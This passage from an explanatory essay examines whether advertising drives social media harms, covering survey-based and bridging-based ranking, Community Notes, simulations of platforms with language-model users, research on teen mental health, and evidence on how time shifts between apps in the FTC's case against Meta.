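All this corrects a company's ignorance, and the company in the model has no bad motive. But an advertising company that knew every number in the table would still rather show her 15 items worth nothing to her than 10 items worth 5. The optimists argue that it would hold back because people return more often to feeds they value. Someone who opens the app twice a day for 10 items sees more advertisements than someone who opens it once for 15. The companies have some evidence on whether people do return more often to feeds they value.

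### Quality ratings and long experiments

An item's quality rating is a score that doesn't depend on who is looking at the item. Paid raters or a trained classifier score the item for, say, informativeness or spam, and the company adds the score to its ranking formula.

Before 2018, YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months, watch time had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment, removing some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. A month later, in 2019, this group was seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues, who report both cases, say that companies typically decide whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks. On that schedule,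 both companies would have chosen the ranking that led to less use in the long run.

These results are the best support for the claim that patience is profitable, but they are small and few, and they concern clickbait and trash, which people soon come to resent. Neither shows that a company would profit from removing something people continue to like, such as the videos that keep a teenager up until 2 a.m.

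Quality ratings fail because they give each post one score for all users. Diet videos, for example, are fine for most people but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

In a long experiment, the company exempts a random group of users from a change for a year or more, then compares how often they and other users come back. This catches slow effects that a two-week test misses. A single platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms never keep a comparison group for longer than a business quarter, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*. A small company can't spare the users, and even a large one can't run enough of these experiments at once to test every weight in its formula.

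### Asking people, and predicting what they would say

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". An obvious remedy is to use this feedback. The platform asks a random sample of users to rate the item they have just seen, for example on whether it was worth their time. Because the company chooses whom to ask, the answers don't come mainly from the small group of heavy users who supply most of the likes and comments.

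Survey answers depend heavily on wording. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. They also tend to give everything four or five out of five, which is why YouTube has offered choices running up to "absolutely outstanding". Surveys also produce far too few answers to rank a feed with.

Companies therefore train a model on the answers they have, to predict what each user would say about each item. Its inputs are largely engagement predictions the company already makes, and its output is a probability. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop were already using surveys about single items. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

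In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that models that predict users' survey answers bring people back more often. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) has since provided some. Meta asked viewers how well a video matched their interests and built a model to predict their answers. When the model labelled a video a match, it was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Meta's old rule of thumb. Meta then modestly boosted videos with high predictions and demoted those with low ones. In a test on more than 10 million users, low survey ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and retention, the rate at which people keep coming back, also improved. This is good evidence that asking people can be good for business. But Meta asked about interests, and people can be very interested in videos they wish they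 could stop watching.

### Re-ranking three posts

How much a survey changes depends on the weight the company gives it. The angry claim, the holiday photograph and the tax guide from the first section had engagement scores of 1.20, 0.60 and 0.52. The predicted chances that the user would call them worth her time were 20%, 60% and 70%. Each new score is

score = engagement score + survey weight × predicted chance

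| Survey weight | Angry claim | Photograph | Tax guide | Order from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.52 | Claim, photograph, guide |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.22 | Claim, guide, photograph |
| 1.4 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.50 | Guide, claim, photograph |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.92 | Guide, photograph, claim |

The guide overtakes the photograph at a weight of 0.8 and overtakes the claim at 1.36. The photograph overtakes the claim at 1.5. At a weight of 0.5, the company could truthfully say that its ranking uses people's own judgements, yet the order of these posts would not change.

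This assumes that the predictions differ clearly between posts. A weak model's predictions bunch around the average, perhaps at 46%, 52% and 54%. The survey term would then need a weight of 8.5 for the guide to overtake the claim. At that weight, an error of five percentage points in one prediction shifts a post's score by more than 0.4, which is five times the gap between the engagement scores of the photograph and the guide. If the company lowers the weight to limit the effect of such errors, the survey term does little to change the ranking.

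*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, describes a more cautious formula. An item's score gets a fixed boost if its predicted chance of a good answer is above 76%, and loses some fraction of the shortfall if that chance is below 38%. Items in between keep their original scores. With the invented scores above, the photograph and the guide would not change, and the angry claim would lose at most 0.18 and stay on top.

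### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people approve of across a divide. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, want it to counter the advantage that divisive posts have in competing for attention. It requires data on people's reactions and a way to sort those people into opposed groups. The simplest version, one of two in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), ranks items by their lowest approval rate in any group. Suppose 90% of the left and 20% of the right approve of one post, while 50% and 48% approve of another. The first post has the higher average, 55% to 49%, but the second ranks higher because its lowest rate is 48% rather than 20%.

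X uses a subtler version in Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections to posts and rate one another's work. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out its formula:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's slant × note's slant)

The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings. If only right-leaning raters like a right-leaning note, the product of the slants explains their ratings, and the note gets a low helpfulness score. If both sides like it, slant can't explain the ratings, so the helpfulness score has to be high. X publishes a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5.

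This caution also keeps helpful notes from being published. X has published only 8.3% of the notes that volunteers submitted, after an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most of the people who will ever see the post have already seen it. When Truong and colleagues ran X's software on simulated ratings, it held back more than 40% of the helpful notes in every realistic condition they tried.

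Ovadya and Thorburn accept that more bridging means less optimising for engagement, and leave open how much a company would lose. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested bridging and similar feeds on real users and found that time spent rose slightly on one platform and fell slightly on two (a later section describes the experiment). Bridging also addresses only hostility between groups, so people on the left and right can still lose sleep watching videos that both sides like.

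### Feeds that people describe for themselves

Users can also write down what they want from their feed, and a language model can sort the posts accordingly. Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Improving social media for democratic discourse* as a way to make feeds follow people's conscious goals instead of their habits.

People don't know how to say what they want from a feed. They ask for funny posts, for example, without considering how much sarcasm they will tolerate. Popowski, Wu and colleagues call this the "articulation gap" in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). They had 400 people describe a feed for the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about cases they had overlooked, while the rest revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed and 29% preferred the one from their first description.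 Those who worked alone were about evenly split.

An interview helps only people who complete it, and on most platforms no more than a few per cent of users use the ranking controls. In 2021 Meta found that 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on themselves. When the app hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Changing the default therefore changed the outcome for about a third of users.

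### Whether coming back means being better off

Critics can object that retention is just engagement over a longer period. A platform can count return visits, and a company that maximises them still wants as much of people's attention as it can get. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and gave weight to watch time. Clicks fell at first and retention rose in the long run, as the optimists would predict, but YouTube's critics now complain about the long hours people spend watching.

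Jonathan Stray, who worked on several of these studies, replied in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that when people return to a product for months or years, "they're getting something out of it". The model of impulsive and reflective preferences partly supports him, because it assumes that the reflective side decides whether to open the app. But the user in the table kept coming back to every feed that was worth more than nothing to her, so the company would have seen a problem in its retention data only when she was about to quit. The company learns even less from a return visit prompted by a notification or a fear of missing out.

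The experiment by Bakhshi and colleagues complicates the optimists' case. Their survey asked people how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers raised the accuracy of predictions about who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%. Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" didn't improve the predictions. A link may appear over years rather than a day, but for now this evidence gives a company reason to rank by what brings people back and ignore what they think is worthwhile. Users did gain something from the ranking change. In a 14-day test, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content by 1.36%, while visits per user rose by just 0.03%.

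A better defence is to stop treating retention as the goal. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines the goal as what people want when they think ahead. It treats users' own settings as the best evidence of this, followed by surveys and then predictions based on surveys. Outsiders would check the results by asking people whether they regret their time on the platform. If many do, the design is failing them, even if they return often.

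Even so, the evidence doesn't show that better design can remove the harm. Cunningham and colleagues found that experimental changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ). These experiments can miss effects on what creators make, so the finding doesn't prove that ranking is harmless. Companies have had more success reducing specific problems, such as strangers contacting teenagers.

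### Cheating, and choosing the values

People will try to cheat any signal that decides who gets seen. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, Community Notes broke down completely once about 12% of raters consistently voted against helpful notes, even without coordinating. Users of other platforms report posts they merely dislike, hoping fewer people will see them.

Ranking by engagement is no safer from manipulation than ranking by user surveys. In 2019 Facebook found that people abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, were running many of the most popular pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native Americans, mostly by reposting material that had already done well. Companies can limit any one user's influence on the ranking, and random surveys are harder to rig than likes because a troll can't choose to receive one. But surveys don't stop a company's own staff from trying out wordings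 until an innocent-looking question justifies a demotion they already wanted.

Someone also has to decide what "better" means. Free expression conflicts with safety, and what people ask for can conflict with their health. Stray, Halevy and colleagues raise the case of a user who asks for diet videos when the platform has inferred that she has an eating disorder, but they don't settle it. They answer the general objection by arguing that nobody can avoid choosing, because a system that ranks posts must have some objective, and ranking by engagement is a choice too. They would consult everyone affected, including people who don't use the platform. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes the choice in terms of 19 basic values from cross-cultural psychology that a feed could amplify or dampen. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* proposes requiring companies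 to publish their ranking weights and let users pick between rankings.

These proposals make the choice more open, but surveys in the feed won't reach people whom the platform harms even though they don't use it, like the schoolchildren in Harris's example.

### Why companies have not already done it

If better feeds earned as much as current ones, companies that run thousands of tests a year would probably have found them. Meta's use of surveys shows that they partly have. Cooper and Arnao argue that weak competition explains why they haven't gone further, because people stay where their friends are and a dominant platform can therefore neglect its users. But more competition might not help. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, it makes services worse when users have no spare attention, and Cooper and Arnao concede that rivals mostly learned better ways to maximise engagement from TikTok's arrival.

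The Knight-Georgetown Institute's commentary gives a more mundane reason. Companies often tie employees' bonuses and promotions to engagement, so nobody gains by proposing a change that looks like a failure for its first three months. A board could change those incentives without giving up advertising. But the commentary finds new feed designs most promising on platforms that don't rely on selling impressions and clicks. One of its examples is Hinge, a dating app that charges some of its users and asks people whether their dates went well. Pinterest, discussed in a later section, may be an exception.

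Cheng and colleagues expect that a change won't last if it reduces ad impressions too much. Both of Meta's published survey experiments had no such problem, because engagement went up. A feed that halved the number of people losing sleep but cut time spent by a tenth probably wouldn't last, even if every user surveyed called it an improvement.

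## The case that advertising is not the main cause

Tristan Harris and the designers of better feeds disagree about advertising, but both assume that companies' decisions cause much of the harm. Other researchers and writers doubt this. Some think that people in any large open network will sort themselves into camps and reward partisan voices, regardless of who pays for the network or how it orders posts. Others think that critics exaggerate the harm, or that it falls mostly on particular people who see particular content.

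### A network without advertisers

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built an artificial platform with 500 users, no advertisements and no company, because nobody can rerun a real platform without its owner. A language model, GPT-4o-mini in the main runs, plays each user from a description of a person. They based the descriptions on the American National Election Studies, a survey of American voters that records details such as age, income, religion, party and interests. A language model then added a plausible job and more detailed hobbies.

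The simulation runs for 10,000 steps. At each step the program picks a user at random, and the model playing that user can write a post about a news story, repost something from the feed or follow another user. The feed holds ten posts, five from accounts the user follows and five from strangers, with much-reposted posts more likely to appear.

Three familiar problems emerged. One was that users mostly followed members of their own party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index:

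E–I index = (links between parties − links within parties) / all links

The index runs from −1, when the parties are completely separate, to 1. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so only about 8 links in 100 crossed party lines. Attention was also very unequal. A tenth of the users held 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged 0.11, so partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. In one run there was practically no correlation.

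The standard feed in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation chose half its posts by popularity, so their statement that these problems arose "in the absence of recommendation algorithms" isn't quite right. A fairer test is the version that showed strangers' posts newest first. The parties were no less separate in that version, and partisan users had an even larger advantage. But the Gini coefficient for followers, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same number) to 1 (one user has them all), fell from 0.83 to 0.51. In this simulation, then, engagement-based ranking accounts for much of the inequality, but party sorting and the partisan advantage arise without it.

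### How reposts build the network

Larooij and Törnberg blame a feedback loop between reposting and following. When Ben reposts an angry post by Carla, his followers see it, and some who had never heard of her start to follow her. Her next post starts with a larger audience, so it gets more reposts and brings her more followers. Since people tend to repost what stirs their emotions and suits their side, emotional and partisan writers gain followers faster, and everyone's feed comes to contain more of their posts.

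In an invented example, a calm writer and an angry one each start with 100 followers. Each time they post, 2% of the calm writer's followers repost it, compared with 4% of the angry writer's, and each repost brings one new follower. After 50 posts, the calm writer has about 270 followers and the angry one about 710. This would happen in a purely chronological feed without a single advertisement. (The partisan advantage in the simulation was much weaker than the angry writer's advantage here.)

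They then tried six remedies, each in a more extreme form than a company would be likely to adopt.

| Remedy | What improved | What did not improve, or got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts newest first | The most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203 | Parties as separate as before; partisan users gained a larger advantage |
| Favour posts with few reposts | The most-followed user had 132 followers | No measurable change in party sorting or the partisan advantage |
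| Favour posts from the other party | Very little | Users still engaged mainly with their own side |
| Favour posts that software scores highly for empathy and reasoning | Links across parties rose from about 8% to 13%; the partisan advantage shrank substantially | Attention became somewhat more unequal |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Very little | Users followed and reposted more, with the same partisan preferences |
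| Hide users' biographies | Very little | Attention became slightly more unequal |

The empathy remedy is similar to the bridging-based ranking described earlier, but it scores a post's wording instead of checking who approves of it. It did best overall, though 87% of links still stayed within a party.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that adjusting feeds won't be enough and that platforms may need a different basic structure. However, all six remedies left reposting in place. The feedback is a plausible explanation of the results, but it still needs to be tested by removing reposts that reach strangers and seeing whether the problems go away.

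The simulation also covers only part of what critics complain about. It can't test for effects such as lost sleep, because its users are simulated. Even on politics, the results concern who follows whom and who gets noticed, and it isn't obvious that unequal attention harms anyone, since a few singers and novelists also get most of the attention in their fields.

### Whether simulated users behave like people

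A language model told to be a strong Democrat who hates Donald Trump may stick to that description more closely than any real Democrat would. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) tested this on the same artificial platform in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*. They kept the platform unchanged but removed statements from the descriptions of the simulated users about whom the user loves and hates, which party she belongs to, and how she voted in 2020. The descriptions still said whether she leaned liberal or conservative and which national problems worried her.

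With the full descriptions, almost no links crossed party lines. As the partisan statements were removed, the share of cross-party links rose towards 21.5%, the figure other researchers had found among American legislators on Twitter. No version matched every real-world figure. For example, removing only the loves and hates brought users' stated feelings about the parties into line with the survey but left the network as divided as before.

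Much of the division in the 2025 simulation therefore probably came from the way Larooij and Törnberg described the users. But this doesn't make advertising the cause, because the less partisan users were still divided on a platform without ads. If members of two equal-sized parties followed people at random, about half of the links would cross party lines. Among the less partisan users, the share was still well below half.

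Even the layout of a description can change a simulation's results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave 100 simulated users the same descriptions either as bullet points or as prose. They measured how far users kept to people who shared their views, on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the layout shifted the result by 0.194 when GPT-5.2 simulated the users and by 0.002 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Changing the number of recommended posts never shifted it by more than 0.015. Larooij and Törnberg saw the same general pattern when they repeated their basic simulation with two other models, but small differences between their remedies deserve little weight.

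Simulated users can also be too agreeable. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researchers' guide to language models, warns that simulated discussions often drift towards consensus where real ones would stay hostile.

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) added news stories to the feeds of thousands of simulated users. These users then engaged with more news, just as people had watched more news in a comparable experiment. This is a reason to use simulations to choose which ideas to try on people. But predicting that people will read more news when they see more of it is easier than predicting whom they will follow over thousands of steps.

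*Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025) describes a simulation, without language models, in which users become divided by opinion even though no algorithm filters what they see. It scatters 100 users with one of two opinions across 20 groups. Each user meets ten random members of her group and moves to another group if too few of them agree with her. In an evenly mixed group, the chance that none of the ten agrees with her is 1 in 1,024, so if she leaves only in that case, she almost never leaves. If she also leaves when just one agrees, the chance rises to 11 in 1,024. This is enough to start a cascade, because each departure leaves the others who share her opinion more outnumbered and so more likely to leave. The groups end up almost completely divided, although every user would have stayed if two of the ten people she met had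 agreed with her.

Törnberg doubts that this happens on X, Bluesky or Facebook. Unfollowing an account changes the user's own feed but hardly affects anyone else's, so these networks probably end up no more uniform than their users want. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how much uniformity their users want, which the descriptions in the simulation seem to have exaggerated.

Bluesky carried no advertising in its early years, yet *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) reports that followers became more concentrated on a few accounts as the network grew, and that it was coming to resemble older platforms. This gives some real-world support to the structural explanation of unequal attention, but the findings don't cover hostility.

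The best evidence against the structural view comes from an experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, which a later section examines. According to Nature Asia, people assigned to X's algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Ranking can therefore change who follows whom, so the network isn't simply what people would have built anyway. Yet moving people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect on whom they followed. We would expect this from the feedback Larooij and Törnberg describe, because accounts that people have started following stay in their feeds after they leave the algorithmic one.

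### How much harm there is to explain

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, has studied young people's mental health for 20 years. In *The great rewiring* (Odgers, 2024), she reviewed *The Anxious Generation*, a bestseller in which the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for an epidemic of mental illness among teenagers. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects as large as Haidt suggests and had found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". Most of the data are correlations. When studies that follow people over time do find a link, she says, young people who already have problems use social media more, or use it differently.

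In a 2026 talk summarised in Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, Odgers pointed instead to the adults around children. More than twice as many American parents died of overdoses in 2021 as in 2011, and the mental health of the people raising children is among the best predictors of how those children fare. Her review still called for "considerable reforms" to the platforms, and she wants to tax them to pay for school counsellors and drop-in centres. She opposes bans partly because they would let the platforms avoid responsibility.

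Andrew Przybylski, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, objects to blaming social media in general. In *How the social media debate on teen mental health is missing the point*, Przybylski (2025) complained that headlines ignore the complex factors involved. His team's work on 120,000 English adolescents found negligible effects of moderate technology use, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. The team also studied 12,000 adolescents over time and found that social media use wasn't a strong predictor of life satisfaction. In the Huo Family Foundation's *In Conversation With…Andrew Przybylski*, he said that the quality of people's time online matters more than the quantity, and that their reasons for using social media matter more than the content. He also told the University of Oxford (2025) that most research overlooks young people who already have diagnosed conditions.

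Social media could badly harm a small group of people without affecting the average much. Suppose it lowers the well-being of 5% of teenagers by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average loss is 0.05 standard deviations, the same as if every teenager lost that amount, which is too little to notice. A small average loss therefore doesn't rule out serious harm to a few.

Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, reply that the sceptics conflate whether social media caused the rise in teenage mental illness in the 2010s with whether the product is safe for a child who uses it today. A product can be unsafe even if something else caused the rise. They cite an internal Instagram survey in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week and 28% had witnessed bullying. Studies of average mood can easily miss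 such experiences, and Platformer criticised Odgers for leaving them out of her talk.

The Instagram figures became public through a whistleblower, Arturo Béjar. According to the University of Oxford, Przybylski complains that technology companies are reluctant to share the data that could show what is harmful. His complaint is fair, but what has leaked isn't reassuring. However, a survey of bad experiences can't show how many the same teenagers would have had on a platform with a different design or business model.

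Newer evidence also complicates Odgers's claim about which comes first. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. It suggests that compulsive use and depressive symptoms can each make the other worse in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls, though anxiety showed no such cycle. If so, depressed teenagers do use the apps more compulsively, as Odgers would expect, but they may also become more depressed as a result. The finding concerns compulsive use, so it is compatible with most teenagers coming to little harm. (A later section covers the experiments on well-being.)

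Advertising could be the main cause of the harm even if the harm is as small as the sceptics say. If an app made 5 users in 1,000 sleep badly, instead of the 50 in the earlier example, advertising could still be responsible for all 5.

Haidt, Rausch and the Harris Poll asked Americans aged 18 to 27 which products they wished nobody had invented. The figure was 47% for TikTok and 34% for Instagram, but only 15% for YouTube, which is also ad-funded. For Netflix, which earns most of its money from subscriptions, it was 17%. Regret is a crude measure, and people may forgive YouTube a great deal because it teaches them practical skills. Still, if advertising were enough to make people regret an app, YouTube's figure should be closer to TikTok's.

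### Infinite scroll and drying paint

Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, calls Meta "a terrible company" but thinks its critics have misunderstood the problem. In Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026), he describes the research behind the alarm about children as "shaky, often contradictory". He makes a more original argument in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), which he wrote after two American juries found against Meta.

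Section 230, an American law, protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided it by suing over design features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications. Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram that keeps all these features but shows only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would be addicted to it or sue over it. He concludes that the features matter only because of the content they deliver, so one can't blame the design separately. He quotes the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who says the line between design and publishing decisions "seems illusory". The judge in the California case disagreed and let the claims go to trial as claims about "product design and other non-speech issues".

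The paint example shows that these features do little harm without engaging content. It doesn't show that they do no harm with it. A loudspeaker that plays silence keeps nobody awake, but the neighbours still have reason to care about the volume. In an invented trial with 1,000 users in each group, the number still watching after midnight might be:

| | Autoplay off | Autoplay on |
|---|---|---|
| Paint drying | 0 | 0 |
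| Ordinary videos | 30 | 50 |

Masnick compares the two numbers under "autoplay on" and concludes that content makes the difference. The plaintiffs compare the two numbers for ordinary videos, where autoplay keeps another 20 people up. Both comparisons are sound, because the harm depends on content and design together. Some features can do harm even when the content is dull, such as a phone notification that wakes someone at 3 a.m.

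Masnick's argument is stronger when applied to ranking. A company can switch off autoplay for every video without favouring any of them, but it can't change its ranking weights without changing what people read. A court that punishes a company for its ranking therefore comes close to punishing an editor. This is an objection to a legal remedy, and it could be right even if the ranking does a lot of harm.

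His argument is also a better defence of infinite scroll than of advertising. Even if all the harm comes through content, the company still decides how much harmful content to show, and in Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski's model, advertising can make it profitable to show more. He also can't easily cite Przybylski in support, because Przybylski thinks that people's reasons for using social media matter more than the content.

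### What would happen without advertising

If Harris is right, a platform that replaced advertising with another source of income and kept the same users would lose its reason to hold people longer than they want to stay. Compulsive use and hostile content should then both decline.

The structural view implies that if a company gave up advertising but still let people follow strangers and repost them, the parties would stay apart and partisan users would keep their small advantage. If the company also gave up engagement-based ranking, attention would become more equal, but the parties would mix no more than before. The view also implies that an ad-funded network without reposts could be calmer than an ad-free network with them, which critics of advertising would not expect. The view would be seriously weakened if people mixed far more across party lines on an ad-free network with reposts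 than similar people did on an ad-funded one. The comparison has to be between similar people because those who choose to join an ad-free network may have been less quarrelsome to begin with.

Odgers's argument implies that teenagers' average mental health would hardly change. Przybylski's implies that researchers should not focus on the average, which affects how they should design a trial. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. Detecting an average improvement of 0.05 would take about 6,400 teenagers per group. If researchers could identify in advance the 5% who would each gain a full standard deviation, 16 per group would be enough.

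Masnick argues that removing advertisements would not help users who kept seeing the same posts. Researchers can test the part of his argument about design without waiting for a company to change its business model. They can leave participants' videos unchanged, switch off autoplay for half the participants, and record when everyone goes to sleep.

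## Whether platforms compete for a fixed amount of attention

Critics of ad-funded platforms often say that attention is zero-sum, meaning that companies fight over a fixed total and each gains only what another loses. That runs together three claims:

1. The day is finite.
2. People's total time on social media is fixed.
3. Any time that one platform gains is time that its rivals lose.

The limited number of hours in a day doesn't fix how much time people spend on social media. A woman who spends 20 more minutes on TikTok must spend 20 fewer on something else, which could be Instagram, a television series or sleep. If her total time on social media were fixed, all 20 minutes would have to come from other platforms. If it isn't fixed, some of them may still come from other platforms, so the claim that platforms take time from their rivals can be partly true.

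Whether platforms compete for a fixed amount of attention matters for Tristan Harris's "race to the bottom", in which each company copies its rivals' tricks to avoid losing users' time to them. If most of the time gained through these tricks comes from sleep rather than from rival platforms, a company without rivals would have much the same reason to use them.

Researchers test the claim about rivals by measuring diversion, the share of the time lost by one app that moves to a given other app or activity:

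diversion from A to B = minutes gained by B / minutes lost by A

If people spend 50 fewer minutes on Facebook and 10 more on TikTok as a result, diversion to TikTok is 20%. If platforms could gain time only from one another, diversion to all the other platforms would add up to 100%. The test is imperfect because it usually measures where time goes when people use an app less, while the claim is about where time comes from when they use an app more. Someone who gives up Instagram for a month may read novels instead, but that doesn't prove that an extra minute on Instagram would come from reading novels.

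### Blocking apps, and paying people to use them less

In *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2022) studied 374 people, mostly from university research pools, who had agreed to have parental-control software on their Android phones. In April 2021 the software blocked Instagram for 124 of them and YouTube for another 127, for one or two weeks. The other 123 kept both apps.

People who lost Instagram spent about 23% more time on other social apps, but this replaced only a small part of their Instagram time. By one estimate, 8% of that time went to TikTok, 7% to Facebook and 3% to Twitter, while 82% was spent off the phone. For YouTube, 93% was spent off the phone. Because the sample was small, the off-phone share for Instagram could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 94%. Some of the lost YouTube time went to YouTube on a computer, where it still worked and people watched about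 nine more minutes a day. In the published version, *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (2025), Aridor again found that people turned to several kinds of app but also "substantially" to activities away from screens.

*Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in June 2023. The researchers recruited 3,500 Facebook users and 2,768 Instagram users and offered a random half of each group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of the app. The offer lasted four weeks. In the last three, it reduced Facebook use by about 56 minutes a day and Instagram use by about 35. The researchers' software recorded how participants spent that time instead.

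| Where the time went | Time cut from Facebook | Time cut from Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's other app (Instagram or Facebook) | 5.0% | 13.4% |
| Snapchat | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| TikTok | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| YouTube | 8.4% | 18.9% |
| Web browser | 9.5% | 18.3% |
| Games | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| All other apps | 17.9% | 4.6% |
| Off the phone | 39.3% | 29.2% |

The four rows for social platforms add up to 19% for Facebook and 45% for Instagram. People who cut Facebook by 56 minutes a day therefore spent about 45 fewer minutes a day on these platforms in total, which couldn't have happened if the total were fixed. Some of the browser time may have gone to social media sites, and "all other apps" includes a category that contains Twitter and Reddit. Counting all browser and other-app time as social media would raise the sums to 29% and 67%, still well short of 100%.

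Even less of this time goes to other companies, because some of it moves between Meta's own apps, such as from Instagram to Facebook. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube together received 14% of the time people cut from Facebook and 32% of the time they cut from Instagram.

Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta in a court case in which the company wanted to show that it had many competitors, so they had a reason to look for users switching to a wide range of activities. But they based the payments on Meta's own records of use, so nobody could earn money by switching from Facebook on a phone to Facebook on a laptop. Time off the phone could still include watching YouTube on a television. Their estimate for Instagram is also imprecise. Its plausible range, from zero to 59%, overlaps with Aridor's.

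Neither experiment established what people did instead of using their phones. Aridor asked them in surveys, but the answers were inconclusive. This is unfortunate because losing an hour of sleep is very different from losing an hour of daytime television.

Goodman and colleagues use the economist Gary Becker's theory of how people divide their time to explain why more of the time freed from Facebook went to games than to TikTok. Users of a free app mainly give up time, so the app competes with anything else that takes time, even cooking dinner. People also tend to spend much of any freed time on activities that already fill much of their day, and people in the Facebook experiment were playing games for 75 minutes a day before it began.

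John List, one of the economists who ran the experiment, corrected for this in court testimony by dividing each app's share of the freed time by its usual share of people's time. Among people paid to use Facebook less, Instagram received 4 times its usual share, TikTok 2.7 times, YouTube 2.1 times and Snapchat 1.9 times, while no other app received much more than its usual share. The other social platforms are thus the closest substitutes for Facebook, but they usually take up so little of people's time that most of the freed time went elsewhere.

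### Outages, bans and the arrival of TikTok

List gave his evidence in a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. The FTC argued that Meta had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, and that Facebook and Instagram's only real competitors were Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. In November 2025, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). He found that Meta also competes with TikTok and YouTube, and that it has no monopoly once they are included. He called the payment experiment the best single piece of evidence, and also considered what happened when apps suddenly disappeared.

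| Event | What people did |
|---|---|
| YouTube failed for 90 minutes in 2018 | Spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| India banned TikTok in 2020 | Nine months later, spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram |
| Meta's apps failed for several hours in October 2021 | Of all other apps, turned most to TikTok and then to YouTube |
| TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025 | Spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram and 10% or 12% more on Facebook, depending on the measure |

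List compared India with countries that had not banned TikTok but had shown similar trends before India's ban. Relative to those countries, Facebook use in India didn't change and Instagram use rose by only about 25%.

These numbers show that the platforms compete, but they measure the winner's growth relative to its own earlier size. Diversion is the share of the loser's lost hours that goes to the winner. Suppose people in a country spend 100 million hours a day on TikTok and 20 million on Instagram. If a ban on TikTok raises Instagram use by 150%, Instagram gains 30 million hours. Diversion to Instagram is then 30%, and the other 70 million hours have gone elsewhere.

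Evidence from India's TikTok ban suggests that short experiments underestimate diversion between platforms. Facebook use in India was up by a little over 20% two weeks after the ban and by more than 60% after nine months. Friends can move to another app together when a whole country loses one, but if researchers block only one person's Instagram, other apps are a poor replacement because her friends are still posting there.

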